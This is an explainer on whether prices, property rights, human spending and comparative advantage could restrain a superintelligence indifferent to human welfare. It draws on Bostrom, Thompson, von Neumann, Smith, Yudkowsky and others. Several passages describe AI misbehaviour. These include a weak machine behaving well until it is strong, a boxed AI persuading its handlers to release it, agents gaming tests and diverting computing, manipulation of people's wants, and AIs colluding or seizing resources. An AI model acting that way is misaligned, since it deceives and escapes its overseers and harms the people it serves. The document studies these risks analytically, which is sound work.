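# Can markets and human demand constrain a superintelligence that lacks human values?

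## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at practically every task, including planning and persuasion. Economists and philosophers disagree about how such a system would treat people if it gave their welfare no weight. Their stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence with paperclip manufacturing as its top goal, which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers the same machine at an earlier stage, when it needs zinc that people own and can either buy it or take it.

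### Final and instrumental goals

The machine's final goal is paperclips, which it pursues for their own sake. Zinc, electricity, money and a good credit record are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they lead to more paperclips.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even a pointless one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who believes that a fully rational being would discover moral truths and act on them can still accept his thesis, because a system might be highly intelligent in this sense without being fully rational. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't estimate how likely engineers are to build a system with a pointless goal, although Bostrom thinks a simple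 goal is probably easier to build in than a concern for human welfare.

A superintelligence can end up without human values even if nobody intends it. Its designer may specify the wrong goal, or may specify the right one but get a system that learned a different goal that also scored well in training. AI researchers call the task of making a system's goals match what its designers want "alignment", and they call a system "misaligned" when its goals don't match. A misaligned system may be indifferent to people rather than hostile. Thompson, for example, models the paperclip machine as an agent that assigns zero weight to human welfare.

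Very different final goals can lead to the same instrumental ones. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi both do better if they stay in operation, keep their goals intact, improve their technology and acquire resources. A modest final goal may not limit this behavior much. Bostrom imagines a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips, which makes them and then keeps gathering resources to recheck the count. It has no reason to stop unless checking has some downside for it or it finds a better use for the resources.

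Good conduct can also be an instrumental goal. An agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain will miss profitable deals, so a machine with no regard for people may still pay its bills and obey the law. It will do so as long as this brings more paperclips than the alternative. Bostrom worries that the machine's behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it.

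### Prices and opportunity cost

Economists distinguish two reasons for buying something. Final demand is spending on goods for the buyer's own use, as when a household buys bread. Derived demand is demand for an input because it helps make something else, as when a bakery buys flour. The machine's demand for zinc is derived demand, because it buys zinc only to make paperclips.

A price is what a buyer must give up to get a good. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, even if it is plentiful. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, by the economist Anton Korinek (2024), explains that this usage is helpful because a positive price shows that there is a trade-off. His example is a hundred million dollars that could train the next AI system or relieve hunger in Africa. The opportunity cost of using a resource in one way is the value of the best alternative given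 up.

Suppose a tonne of zinc costs $3,000 and lets the machine make a million more paperclips, while $3,000 of electricity would let it make 800,000 more. The machine buys the zinc, at an opportunity cost of 800,000 paperclips. If zinc rises to $4,500 a tonne, $3,000 buys two thirds of a tonne, enough for about 667,000 paperclips, so the machine buys electricity instead. A human factory owner seeking profit would respond in much the same way.

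Theft also has an opportunity cost, because the energy and computing power it takes have other uses. Suppose that stealing the tonne of zinc takes effort worth 300,000 paperclips, and that punishment would lose the machine another 2 million. Buying the tonne at the original price means giving up 800,000 paperclips. Stealing it means giving up, on average, 300,000 plus 2 million times the chance of punishment, so the two options are equal when that chance is one in four. The machine buys the zinc if punishment is likelier than that and steals it if punishment is less likely, and its attitude to the owner is the same in both cases.

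### Buyers, workers and owners

People could have a hold on the machine through three economic roles.

As buyers, humans have money to spend. The paperclip machine does not need anyone to buy its paperclips, since it wants to keep them, which makes it a final consumer itself. But if it needs money for zinc, it must earn that money, perhaps by writing software or designing medicines. As long as its income comes from human customers, it has to make things that people want.

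As workers, people can dig the zinc, drive the trucks and repair the furnaces. The machine has a derived demand for their labour, just as it has for the metal, and it will pay wages if hiring people costs less than the next best way to do the work.

As owners, people control the zinc, the land above it, the power stations and the data centres. An owner needs no skill, because this control comes from a property right, which is a right to use a thing, keep others from using it and sell it, backed by courts and police. Gillian Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that voluntary trade presumes property and contract law, which human societies built for human agents. They found that AI agents still lacked the identity and registration systems that give people and companies access to courts. So for now, the paperclip machine would need a person or a company to own the zinc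 on its behalf.

Losing one of the three roles does not always mean losing the others. Most people pay for what they buy with wages or income from property, so their role as buyers depends on their roles as workers and owners, unless a government or a benefactor supplies the money. A person whose labour has lost its market value may still live well on the rent from a zinc mine. Korinek expects that if AI systems become able to do all human work, and the gains are left to the market, they will go mainly to those who own capital and control the technology. A person with neither a job nor property would have nothing that the machine must pay for.

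### Weak or strong, one or many

A system that plans better than any human may still run on computers that people can switch off. Thompson's first case concerns such a machine. If it steals, a government can fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, cut off its internet access or keep a bond it posted for good behaviour. His harder cases concern a machine that can evade or undo any penalty. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be that strong. He added that even a system on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to let it out.

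Most of the arguments about markets depend on which of these two situations holds. In the first, prices and laws affect the machine roughly as they affect a company. In the second, the chance of punishment in the zinc example falls to zero, so the machine would need another reason to pay. A machine can also move from one situation to the other. While it is weak but expects to become strong, it has a reason to behave well, so a clean record from that period would be poor evidence of what it will do later.

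AI systems in 2026 belong to the first situation, and none is a superintelligence. Gabor Pinter (2026) reports in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* that firms increasingly hand real resources to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some agents have gamed a test without solving the problem it was meant to check. Agents can also harm outsiders. Pinter's example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Thompson, in a June 2026 revision, still treats superintelligence as a future development.

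Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether opportunity cost alone can restrain such agents. In his model, an agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score. Every unit it diverts costs the firm income, and this cost grows as diversion spreads. With less useful AI work available, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work adds more to profit, which makes further diversion less attractive. The restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, because such a loss reduces firms' income but not the agent's score. The restraint also requires the agent to give some weight to the firm's profit, which the paperclip machine would do only while profit was its best way to get zinc.

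The number of independent AIs matters as well as their strength. Bostrom calls a superintelligence a singleton if it faces no significant rivals and can set global policy alone. With many rival AIs, people might play one off against another, or move from a greedy one's territory to a milder one's. Bostrom's argument about the pursuit of resources is strongest for a singleton, and he concedes that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates it in poorly understood ways.

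The number of AIs does not settle which case applies. Software is easy to copy, so a single paperclip maker could run as a million copies with the same final goal, and people would in effect face one party. Several AIs with different goals might also agree not to compete over humans, which would leave people no better off. The number of AIs also does not determine how strong they are. A single AI with no equals could still be weak enough for a court to fine, and many rival AIs could all be too strong for any government to control. If they were, human safety would depend largely on what the rivals had reason to do to one another.

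### The two claims

One claim is that markets would constrain a superintelligence that lacks human values. The machine would need things that people have, people would ask for something in return, and trading for them would usually serve its final goal better than taking them. The claim is about how the machine would act and does not require it to care about anyone. Thompson defends it with a formal model of the choice between trade and theft. The economist Joshua Gans has asked whether a paperclip maximiser might restrain itself, and the economics writer Noah Smith has defended the related view that people would keep paid work alongside far abler machines. Bostrom, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky are among those who doubt the claim. Korinek shares the doubts with respect to wages.

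The other claim is that a takeover by machines might not be a loss. The successor view holds that machines that replaced humans could continue the human line, even if people permanently lost their influence or died out. This is a judgement about value, so evidence about prices and property cannot settle it, and it could be true even if every market constraint failed. Its best-known advocates include the economist Robin Hanson, who regards future machines as humanity's descendants, and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Bostrom and Yudkowsky again disagree.

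## Human spending, and an economy that runs without it

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a country's yearly output), according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. People today mostly make things for other people and spend their pay on what others have made. To earn income from this economy, a machine would have to sell things that humans want. That might not remain true if an economy can work with another kind of buyer.

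### From a purchase to the price of an input

Suppose people in a city start drinking more coffee. Cafés order more beans, and roasters bid up the price. Farmers can then profit by planting more bushes, hiring more pickers and buying more fertiliser, and the fertiliser factory buys more gas. The gas supplier doesn't need to know that people are drinking more coffee. Only the cafés' customers have final demand. Everyone further up the chain has derived demand, which shrinks if the customers switch to tea. Kulveit and colleagues, who also use coffee as their example, add that the customers have money mainly because they do useful work.

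In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, the computer scientist David McAllester (2026) asks what happens to this chain when no human works in production or manages it. He compares purchases to votes on what the economy should make. In his model, the economy's objective is to maximise price-weighted consumption, which is the sum of each good's market price times the quantity that reaches consumers. Some goods have no consumer price to show what they are worth. A car factory uses engines, for example, but households don't buy them separately.

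The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich found a way to derive such prices, which economists call shadow prices. In McAllester's version of the theorem, a production plan is optimal if no small change would improve it. This is true exactly when shadow prices exist at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. Suppose a car sells for $20,000 and its inputs other than the engine cost $15,000. The engine's shadow price is then $5,000. If buyers push the car's price up to $21,000 and the other costs stay the same, the engine's shadow price rises to $6,000, and an engine factory that would have lost money before can now cover its costs.

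An economy without workers could therefore still follow human wants closely. McAllester gets this result by assuming that consumers have money and that the objective counts only what humans buy. He notes that rich people's wants count for more than poor people's, and that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. He also leaves open whether an automated system would keep pursuing the objective as the economy changed. The mathematics does not require the buyers to be human. If AIs can own property and decide what to consume, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out, then prices would reflect their preferences too.

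### "Who will buy?"

A common objection holds that full automation would defeat itself. If machines do all the work, people earn no wages and can't buy what the machines make. Firms that sell to households lose their customers, and so do the firms that supply them. Producers would then have to keep people solvent out of self-interest. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, asks business owners "who will be your consumers?" and recalls that even Henry Ford saw that his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. An essay published by Resilience goes further and claims that the economy as a whole can't accumulate capital without labour and consumers.

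Economic models support parts of this argument. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* finds that labour's share of GDP would converge to zero once computers could do all economically valuable work. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows how a slump might start earlier. Workers spend a large part of what they earn, so if automation moves income away from them, total spending can fall even as the economy becomes able to produce more. The paper also finds that a central bank can turn such a slump into a boom through expansionary policy.

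Workers also matter as savers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help pay for new machines. In this model, fast automation can undermine its own funding because it cuts the wages those savings come from.

Even so, the objection does not show that producers would keep people solvent, partly because no single firm has enough reason to do so. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that know their layoffs erode the demand they all depend on, yet still automate more than is good for them as a group. In an invented example, each of 100 equal firms can replace a $50,000 worker with a $30,000 machine, and half of every dollar of sales is profit. A firm that does this saves $20,000. The worker's lost spending costs the firms a combined $25,000 in profit, but the firm that made the layoff bears only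 $250 of that. So each firm automates, and once all have done so, each has saved $20,000 and lost $25,000. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, only a tax on automation itself removes the excess automation; a universal basic income or a tax on capital income does not.

A single producer that owned everything would not have this coordination problem, but it would have no reason to support its customers either. Ford paid wages and got labour in return. If a machine instead gives a household $100, and the household spends it on goods that took $60 of energy and materials to make, the machine gets its $100 back but has lost the energy and materials. It would have done better to keep them, unless the gift also brought it something else, such as political peace. The paperclip machine would not face a slump in the usual sense either. When sales fall, a human owner closes a factory, but the machine could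 switch it to making paperclips or more machines.

One answer, which Rushkoff attributes to technology billionaires, is that AIs could become the customers, buying energy, memory, network access and processing power to do their jobs better. He doubts this will happen. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents that needed energy to keep running did produce and exchange resources without any economic instructions. But a need for inputs isn't enough to answer the objection, because if an AI buys processing power to design shoes for people, its demand still derives from human demand. The objection fails only if the chain of purchases can form a loop that includes no households.

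### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of such a loop in the 1930s. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) describes an economy in which factories make goods mainly from one another's products. The processes can be circular, as when steel goes into the machines that make steel. Von Neumann asked which processes such an economy would use, what prices it would have and how fast it could grow if every part grew at the same rate.

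He made four main assumptions. Doubling all inputs doubles the output. Natural resources and labour can expand without limit. Nobody consumes anything except as part of production, so workers' necessities count as an input, like coal for a furnace. All income beyond those necessities goes back into production. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* remarks that the model treats workers as draft animals.

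Two rules tie prices to quantities. The economy cannot use more of a good than it has made, and a good left in surplus has a price of zero. No process can earn more than the going rate of interest, and the economy doesn't use a process that earns less. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists. He also proved, under a technical condition that links all the processes, that only one growth factor is possible and that the interest factor equals it. Technology alone determines both factors. A growth factor of 2 means that output doubles each period, and an interest factor of 2 means that a loan of $1 repays $2. The growth factor can be less than 1, in which case the economy shrinks.

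An invented economy with two goods shows how this works. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.2 units of energy and 0.4 machines. Making one machine uses up 0.3 units of energy and 0.1 machines. The economy starts with one unit of energy and one machine. Making two of each takes 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 1 unit of energy and 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 1 machine, which is exactly what it has. The next period it can make four of each, and output can keep doubling every period.

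This economy also has prices and profits. If a unit of energy sells for $4 and a machine for $3, the inputs cost $2 for the energy and $1.50 for the machine. Both producers double their money each period, which matches the growth factor. Everything a producer makes goes to the other producer or into its own next round of production, and households buy none of it.

Now suppose people take 20% of output for their own use. The growth factor then falls from 2 to 1.6. The table compares two blocs that start out equal, one that reinvests everything and one that gives people 20% of its output. Quantities are units of each good.

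| Period | Machine-only bloc | Human-serving bloc | Goods people receive that period | People's share of all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 5 | 32 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 | 27.5 | 2.4% |

After ten periods, the human-serving bloc holds about 10% of all goods, down from half. People receive almost 70 times as much as in the first period, but their share of output has dropped by three quarters.

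Economists have added human consumption to von Neumann's model in a similar way. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* describes Michio Morishima's version, in which demand comes both from industry, which needs inputs, and from owners, who consume a fraction of their profits. In the two-good example, half of output replaces what production used up and the other half is profit. If people consume 20% of output, they take 40% of the profit, and growth falls from 100% to 60% per period.

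*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this reasoning to AI. It calculates von Neumann's growth rate from official data on what 398 sectors of the US economy buy from one another, and from figures for how much equipment each sector needs and how fast that equipment wears out. It concludes that the economy could grow very fast if robots and AIs supplied all labour for free and all output went back into production. *Explosive growth from AI automation* adds that even where human tastes slow GDP growth, they need not limit energy use, chip production or military strength.

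These models show that production need not end in human consumption, but they are much weaker as forecasts. Natural resources are limited, so no economy can double forever. To run without people, the economy would also need machines to do every physical task it depends on. If people still repaired the power lines or ran one necessary step of chip production, the machines would have to give them something in return. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2019) also cautions that in an economy where only firms' investment demand remains, a set of firms that each try to grow may not produce the fastest growth overall.

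A real economy might also move towards the loop slowly and lose output as it does. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models how an economy uses its output as automation rises. Between no automation and a level of 0.25 on the model's scale, consumption falls from 89% of output to 74%, while the share spent replacing worn-out equipment rises from 11% to 22%. Total output falls by about 12%, even though the economy spends more on its machines.

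*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* defines "automation break-away" as the point when automation yields enough resources to fund its own further development without workers' savings. Before that point, a machine pursuing growth has an incentive to ensure that people have income. Afterwards it no longer needs their savings, and if automated production can also supply all its own inputs, it no longer needs them as customers either. Human spending therefore constrains AI systems today, but the constraint would weaken as they became able to supply one another.

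Von Neumann did not say why anyone would want ever more energy and machines, but a machine with a final goal would have a reason. The paperclip maker could start with one unit of stock, let it double for ten periods, and then turn 1,024 units into paperclips. Such an economy would still have final demand, but the demand would be the machine's. The LessWrong essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* argues that standard models treat profit as a means to human consumption, but that if AIs own capital and spend it on their own goals, economists should probably count that spending as consumption.

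### How people could lose economic influence

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence over the economy even if no AI seizes power. They argue that economies serve human interests fairly well because they depend on people. Consumers influence production deliberately when they boycott a company or buy according to their values, but people influence it far more through ordinary purchases and work. If AI replaces human labour, households lose their main source of income and their spending does less to shape what firms produce. People may also make fewer economic decisions, as AI systems choose firms' suppliers and investments or recommend products to customers.

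This outcome could come about even if no firm wants it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Developers can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow wage and safety rules for human workers, but few such rules apply to AI. People who expect AI to take over a profession also have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers even more dependent on AI.

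Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth, but their share of economic influence falls. Most economic activity might come to serve AI operations unrelated to human needs, while GDP growth makes the economy look healthy. The economist Philip Trammell similarly warns that with self-replicating robots, GDP could explode without an explosion in prosperity, or the reverse. The table above shows a case of relative disempowerment, in which people receive more goods each period while their share shrinks.

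In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by other measures. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, whose prices could rise faster than human incomes. Suppose a field would earn its owner $500 a year from wheat or $400 from solar panels, so the owner grows wheat. If AI firms' demand for electricity raises the solar income to $900, the owner will switch to panels unless people will pay much more for bread. People may be as hungry as before, but producers respond to hunger only when hungry people can pay. The same thing happens in the two-bloc economy if the energy supply is fixed and each bloc gets energy in proportion to its spending. A fall in the human share of spending from 10% to 2.4% would then leave people with less than a quarter of the energy they had.

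Shrinking budgets can also make a good disappear. A medicine factory has to cover the cost of its building and equipment however little it sells. If human customers can no longer cover that cost, the factory closes, and even a patient who could pay for a dose can't buy one. Kulveit and colleagues worry that markets might similarly stop maintaining infrastructure and supply chains that human survival depends on. Other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could be cheap at the same time.

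It is less certain that people would become poorer in absolute terms than that their share of the economy would shrink. A small share of a huge economy can buy a great deal, and a medicine factory depends on how much its customers spend in total, not on their share of the economy. People would become poorer only if their incomes fell or the prices of necessities rose faster than their incomes.

### Ownership and redistribution

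The best reply to this argument is that people could own the machines. If humans own the machine-only bloc in the table, its 1,024 units are their savings. They have put off consumption for ten periods and can now consume far more than if they had taken 20% each period. An economy that sells nothing to households might therefore still benefit them. Whether it does depends on who has a claim on the stock and whether they can ever use it.

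Wages may then matter much less than property. But ownership today is very unequal, and the holdings of the owners who consume least grow fastest. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour would weaken society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already hold power. Owners also need to keep control of what they own. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI work done at great speed and scale, and think some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Human ownership also has to be secure, which depends on law and the power to enforce it.

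Governments could spread the income more widely. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, favours a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that would give everyone a stake as capital's share of income grows. He expects the fund to keep demand strong without discouraging investment, whereas he thinks a tax on AI companies would discourage it. Alaska and the United Arab Emirates already have such funds.

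Whether a state could afford this depends on how it raises the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares five policy regimes at four levels of automation and finds that production stabilizes under all of them, but public debt does not. At the model's 2% interest rate, a $100 debt grows to $102 in a year even without new borrowing. The debt of a welfare state that keeps spending more than it collects eventually grows out of control, while a state with enough tax revenue or income from assets can keep paying.

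So redistribution looks economically feasible, and it would keep people in the market as buyers. But needing customers doesn't give producers a reason to fund it, because a producer whose transfer comes back as sales gets back only its own money and has fewer goods. The payments therefore depend on a government that wants to make them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose work it no longer needed, and that AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy. A transfer programme set up while people still had bargaining power might last, or a later government might cut it.

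### Sellers' goals and buyers' wants

If people keep their money and a superintelligence wants it, their demand would determine what the machine sells but would not change its final goal. In McAllester's economy, for example, profit-seeking producers serve consumers without caring about them. Once his economy is in balance, every process in use breaks even, so a machine that only ran a factory would have no surplus to spend on its own goal. A machine that owned scarce land would earn income from it and could become a buyer itself.

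Demand can affect a system's goals earlier, while a developer is still designing it. Customers prefer helpful AI models, so developers train models to be helpful. But customers can reward only the behavior they see, which may not reflect the system's final goal.

The seller may also change what the buyer wants. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that rich economies already work partly this way. When one family buys a new car, the neighbours begin to want one. Companies create wants more directly through advertising, on which Americans spent about $110 billion in 1987, according to a later edition of the book. Galbraith concluded that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." People who buy more may be no better off, because the process that supplies them also raises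 what they feel they need. He made an exception for basic needs such as food, which hungry people want without advertising.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that most wants come from outside the individual but argued that this does not make them unimportant. Nobody would long for novels if nobody had written any, yet literature is still valuable. Hayek also denied that a producer can decide what people will want, because its rivals try to influence them too and consumers learn from one another. Even if a consumer heard from only one producer, Hayek expected other people's example to offset the harm before long. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

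A superintelligence might be such a producer. It would by definition be better at persuasion than any human, although experiments are needed to show how far existing AI systems can change people's wants. The protections that Hayek relied on might also fail. An AI that talks to everyone can influence a person's friends as well as the person, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to take over some of the roles of friends and advisers. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* compares people in this position to a five-year-old child with her parents. The parents can change what she wants without coercion, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new.

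Such a seller would have a reason to steer people towards wants that are cheap to satisfy. Suppose a customer has $100 and wants food that takes $90 of land and energy to produce. If the seller can persuade the customer to spend $50 of it on a virtual world that takes $1 of electricity, it still receives $100 but gives up only $46 of resources, $45 for the remaining food and $1 for the electricity. The customer has chosen freely and may be content. Hunger limits this, as Galbraith's exception implies, but most spending in a rich country goes well beyond what people need to avoid hunger.

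Competition could help if several AIs with different goals had to win the same customers, because one AI might expose another's tricks. But they might compete mainly on how well they manipulate people. The LessWrong essay suggests that law may have to protect adult minds from some kinds of influence, much as it now protects children's. Courts could enforce such a law only against an AI they could detect and punish.

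## Human labour and comparative advantage

Human spending depends largely on wages, and a superintelligence would do practically every task better than people. Economists argue that a more able producer can still gain by hiring a less able one and spending its own time on more valuable work. This explains which jobs people would do, but it doesn't show that those jobs would pay enough to live on.

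### Ricardo's law

The English economist David Ricardo published the argument in 1817, using trade between two countries. In his example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 hours to make a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 hours for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it makes each with less work. Even so, both countries gain if England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine. England then works 200 hours instead of 220, and Portugal works 160 instead of 170.

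The same reasoning applies to an AI and a person. Suppose that in an hour the AI can produce 1,000 units of research or bake 100 loaves, while the person can produce one unit of research or bake five loaves. The AI is a thousand times better at research and twenty times better at baking. But the AI gives up 10 units of research for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only 0.2 units. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in baking, meaning a lower opportunity cost.

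Suppose the person and the AI agree to trade 5 units of research for each loaf. The person bakes five loaves in an hour and receives 25 units, when an hour of her own research would have produced one. The AI gives up 25 units of research for the bread, instead of the 50 it would have given up by baking the loaves itself. Any rate between 0.2 and 10 units per loaf would leave both better off.

Bread stands here for anything the AI wants done, such as repairs to a power line. The AI will trade only if people can provide something it wants and dealing with them takes less time than it saves. Five loaves save the AI three minutes. If it spends longer than that explaining the order and checking the bread, it does better to bake the bread itself.

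### What a worker's upkeep could do instead

The baker's upkeep is the land, energy and materials that keep her alive, including while she sleeps. Ricardo's example leaves upkeep out, because the English and Portuguese workers survive whether or not they trade. Suppose the resources that sustain the baker for each hour of work could instead run the AI for a tenth of an hour. The AI would produce 100 units of research in that time, while the five loaves she bakes in an hour save it only 50. Even if she works unpaid, whoever controls those resources gains 50 units by moving them from her to the AI.

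Trade protects people only while their output is worth more than the resources used for their upkeep would be worth in their best other use. In this example, an hour of baking saves 0.05 AI-hours, but the resources that sustain the baker for that hour could run the AI for 0.1 hours. Making the AI better at research doesn't help her. If it became ten times better, her bread would be worth 500 units instead of 50, but the resources for her upkeep would be worth 1,000 instead of 100.

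The table shows how the result depends on the amount of AI time that her upkeep could run.

| AI-hours her upkeep could run | What the AI would produce with it | What her five loaves save the AI | Most upkeep an hour's work could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 units | 50 units | 5 hours |
| 0.05 | 50 units | 50 units | 1 hour |
| 0.1 | 100 units | 50 units | half an hour |
| 0.5 | 500 units | 50 units | 6 minutes |

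She has a comparative advantage in baking in every row, but in the last two her wages are too low to live on. She could live off her own land if she had enough of it, although she would be turning down an AI's higher offer for it. This protects her only as long as the AI respects her property rights.

### Smith's case for plentiful jobs

Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (March 2024) applies Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to AI. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. He gives the example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals.

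*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which Smith reposted with clarifications in 2026, applies this to medicine. A certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 of value in the appointment but has no more valuable use for the hour. Using the AI for the appointment would gain $1,000 but give up $2,000 of engineering work. The human therefore sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

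In Smith's argument, comparative advantage preserves human work because computing power is limited and people don't need it to think. Readers objected that chips would become so cheap that the limit wouldn't matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand and therefore the value of AI's best uses, so there would always be better uses for AI than the least valuable work. He expects people in a very rich society to pay well for the work left to humans, perhaps $300 for a haircut.

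Cheaper chips would leave comparative advantage intact, but they could still make the baker worse off, because the same land and energy would then run more AI. Smith concedes that, since people and AI both need energy, it could make economic sense to starve people if more energy were enough to make more computing power. As examples of markets doing something similar, he mentions farms that take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops that probably worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

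He offers two reasons why it might not happen with AI. First, energy may not be the main limit on computing power. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little. If factories and equipment are the bottleneck, taking energy from people would produce little extra AI, as in the table's first row. Second, governments would probably tax AI's owners or limit the resources it uses before people starved. In the repost, Smith says most readers missed these conditions, and he calls for limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

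### Sunlight and conquered peoples

Steve Newman answered Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, arguing that the model relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold in a world with strong AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more detailed argument later in 2024, mainly in response to the view that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He also considered whether people could pay to be left alone.

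Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but has no particular reason to pay. Offering human labour in exchange for the sunlight is like trying to sell him a biscuit for $77. He would buy it only if he wanted a biscuit and couldn't get one for less.

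Ricardo's law therefore doesn't guarantee Earth its sunlight. People would have to use that light to make something the superintelligence values more than what it could make with the same light. For the paperclip machine, human labour would have to add more paperclips than the extra energy would. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do this. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept the small loss of energy, but one that lacks human values would not.

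Yudkowsky also points to the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, as Ricardo's law implies, but they could sometimes gain more by taking the land. The two groups traded heavily, in furs and deerskins for example, and Massachusetts for a time accepted Native American shell beads as legal money, but Europeans still took most of the land. Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, so it can't show that trade brings greater gains than conquest.

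His argument refutes the claim that comparative advantage makes superintelligence safe, but it doesn't show that trade would fail. Trade would fail only if human work were worth less than the resources needed to support the workers, and if the superintelligence could take those resources without losing more in the struggle than it gained.

### Horses

Both writers discuss horses, which motor vehicles replaced despite the horses' comparative advantage in pulling things. *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* quotes an estimate that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Suppose a horse earns its owner $5 a day and costs $3 a day to keep. If trucks push down the price of haulage until the horse earns only $2, it is still better at pulling carts than at anything else, but its owner loses $1 a day by keeping it.

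Smith explains that the main problem was that horses needed stables on city land and people's time to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses, even as food was getting cheaper. He doesn't expect people to share the horses' fate, mainly because governments protect human lives and did not protect horses.

Another difference between people and horses is that people can learn new jobs. *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. This helps explain why machines have not made human workers redundant so far. The argument is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would learn the new tasks too, and faster than people. People might keep a comparative advantage in some of these tasks and still not earn enough to live on.

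Horses also never agreed to trade their labour. Their owners decided what work they did and whether they lived, and kept the earnings. People own their labour and can refuse an offer, and many own land or shares and can vote. A person whose work has lost its value is therefore in a much better position than a horse, as long as those rights hold.

### Jobs alongside AGI

Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do. Smith writes about employment in a world where people own the AI and governments still function. He lists AI owning its own means of production as a separate worry. Yudkowsky writes about survival alongside a superintelligence that can take what it wants. If Smith is right, people may keep their jobs for as long as they control AI, but his argument gives a superintelligence no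 reason to let them keep that control.

In 2025 and 2026, writers argued mostly about employment. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. It gives the people work such as making furniture, even when the AIs are better at everything. Krier acknowledged that comparative advantage alone wouldn't ensure that people flourish. The tool's result also depends on having only ten AIs. If running an eleventh costs less than keeping the ten people, an employer doesn't need those people.

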